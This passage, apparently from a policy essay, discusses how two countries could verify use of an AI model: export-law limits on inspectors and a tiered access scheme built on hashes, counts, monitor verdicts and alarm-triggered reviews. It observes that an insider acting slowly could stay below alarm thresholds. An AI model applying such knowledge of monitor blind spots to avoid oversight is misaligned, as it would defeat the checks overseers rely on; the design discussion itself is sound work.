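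Export law could also stop the inspection. An inspector from the other country is a foreign national, so showing them the weights or source code could be a deemed export if the model is controlled technology. The governments would need to arrange a licence or an exemption in advance. Lutnick's letter of 26 June is a loose precedent because it exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from the requirement.

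The parties could tie the verifier's access to the strength of the evidence of misuse. Normally, the verifier would receive only hashes, counts and the monitor's verdicts. If the records had an unexplained gap, inspectors could visit the machines and check their wiring. A panel from both countries could read the text of particular requests at the shared facility, but only after a serious alarm that remained unresolved. This would protect most users' privacy and most of the host's secrets. As with sealed logs, it would miss an insider who worked slowly enough to avoid raising alarms, unless the panel also read a random sample of requests. A host with military users would probably resist such sampling.
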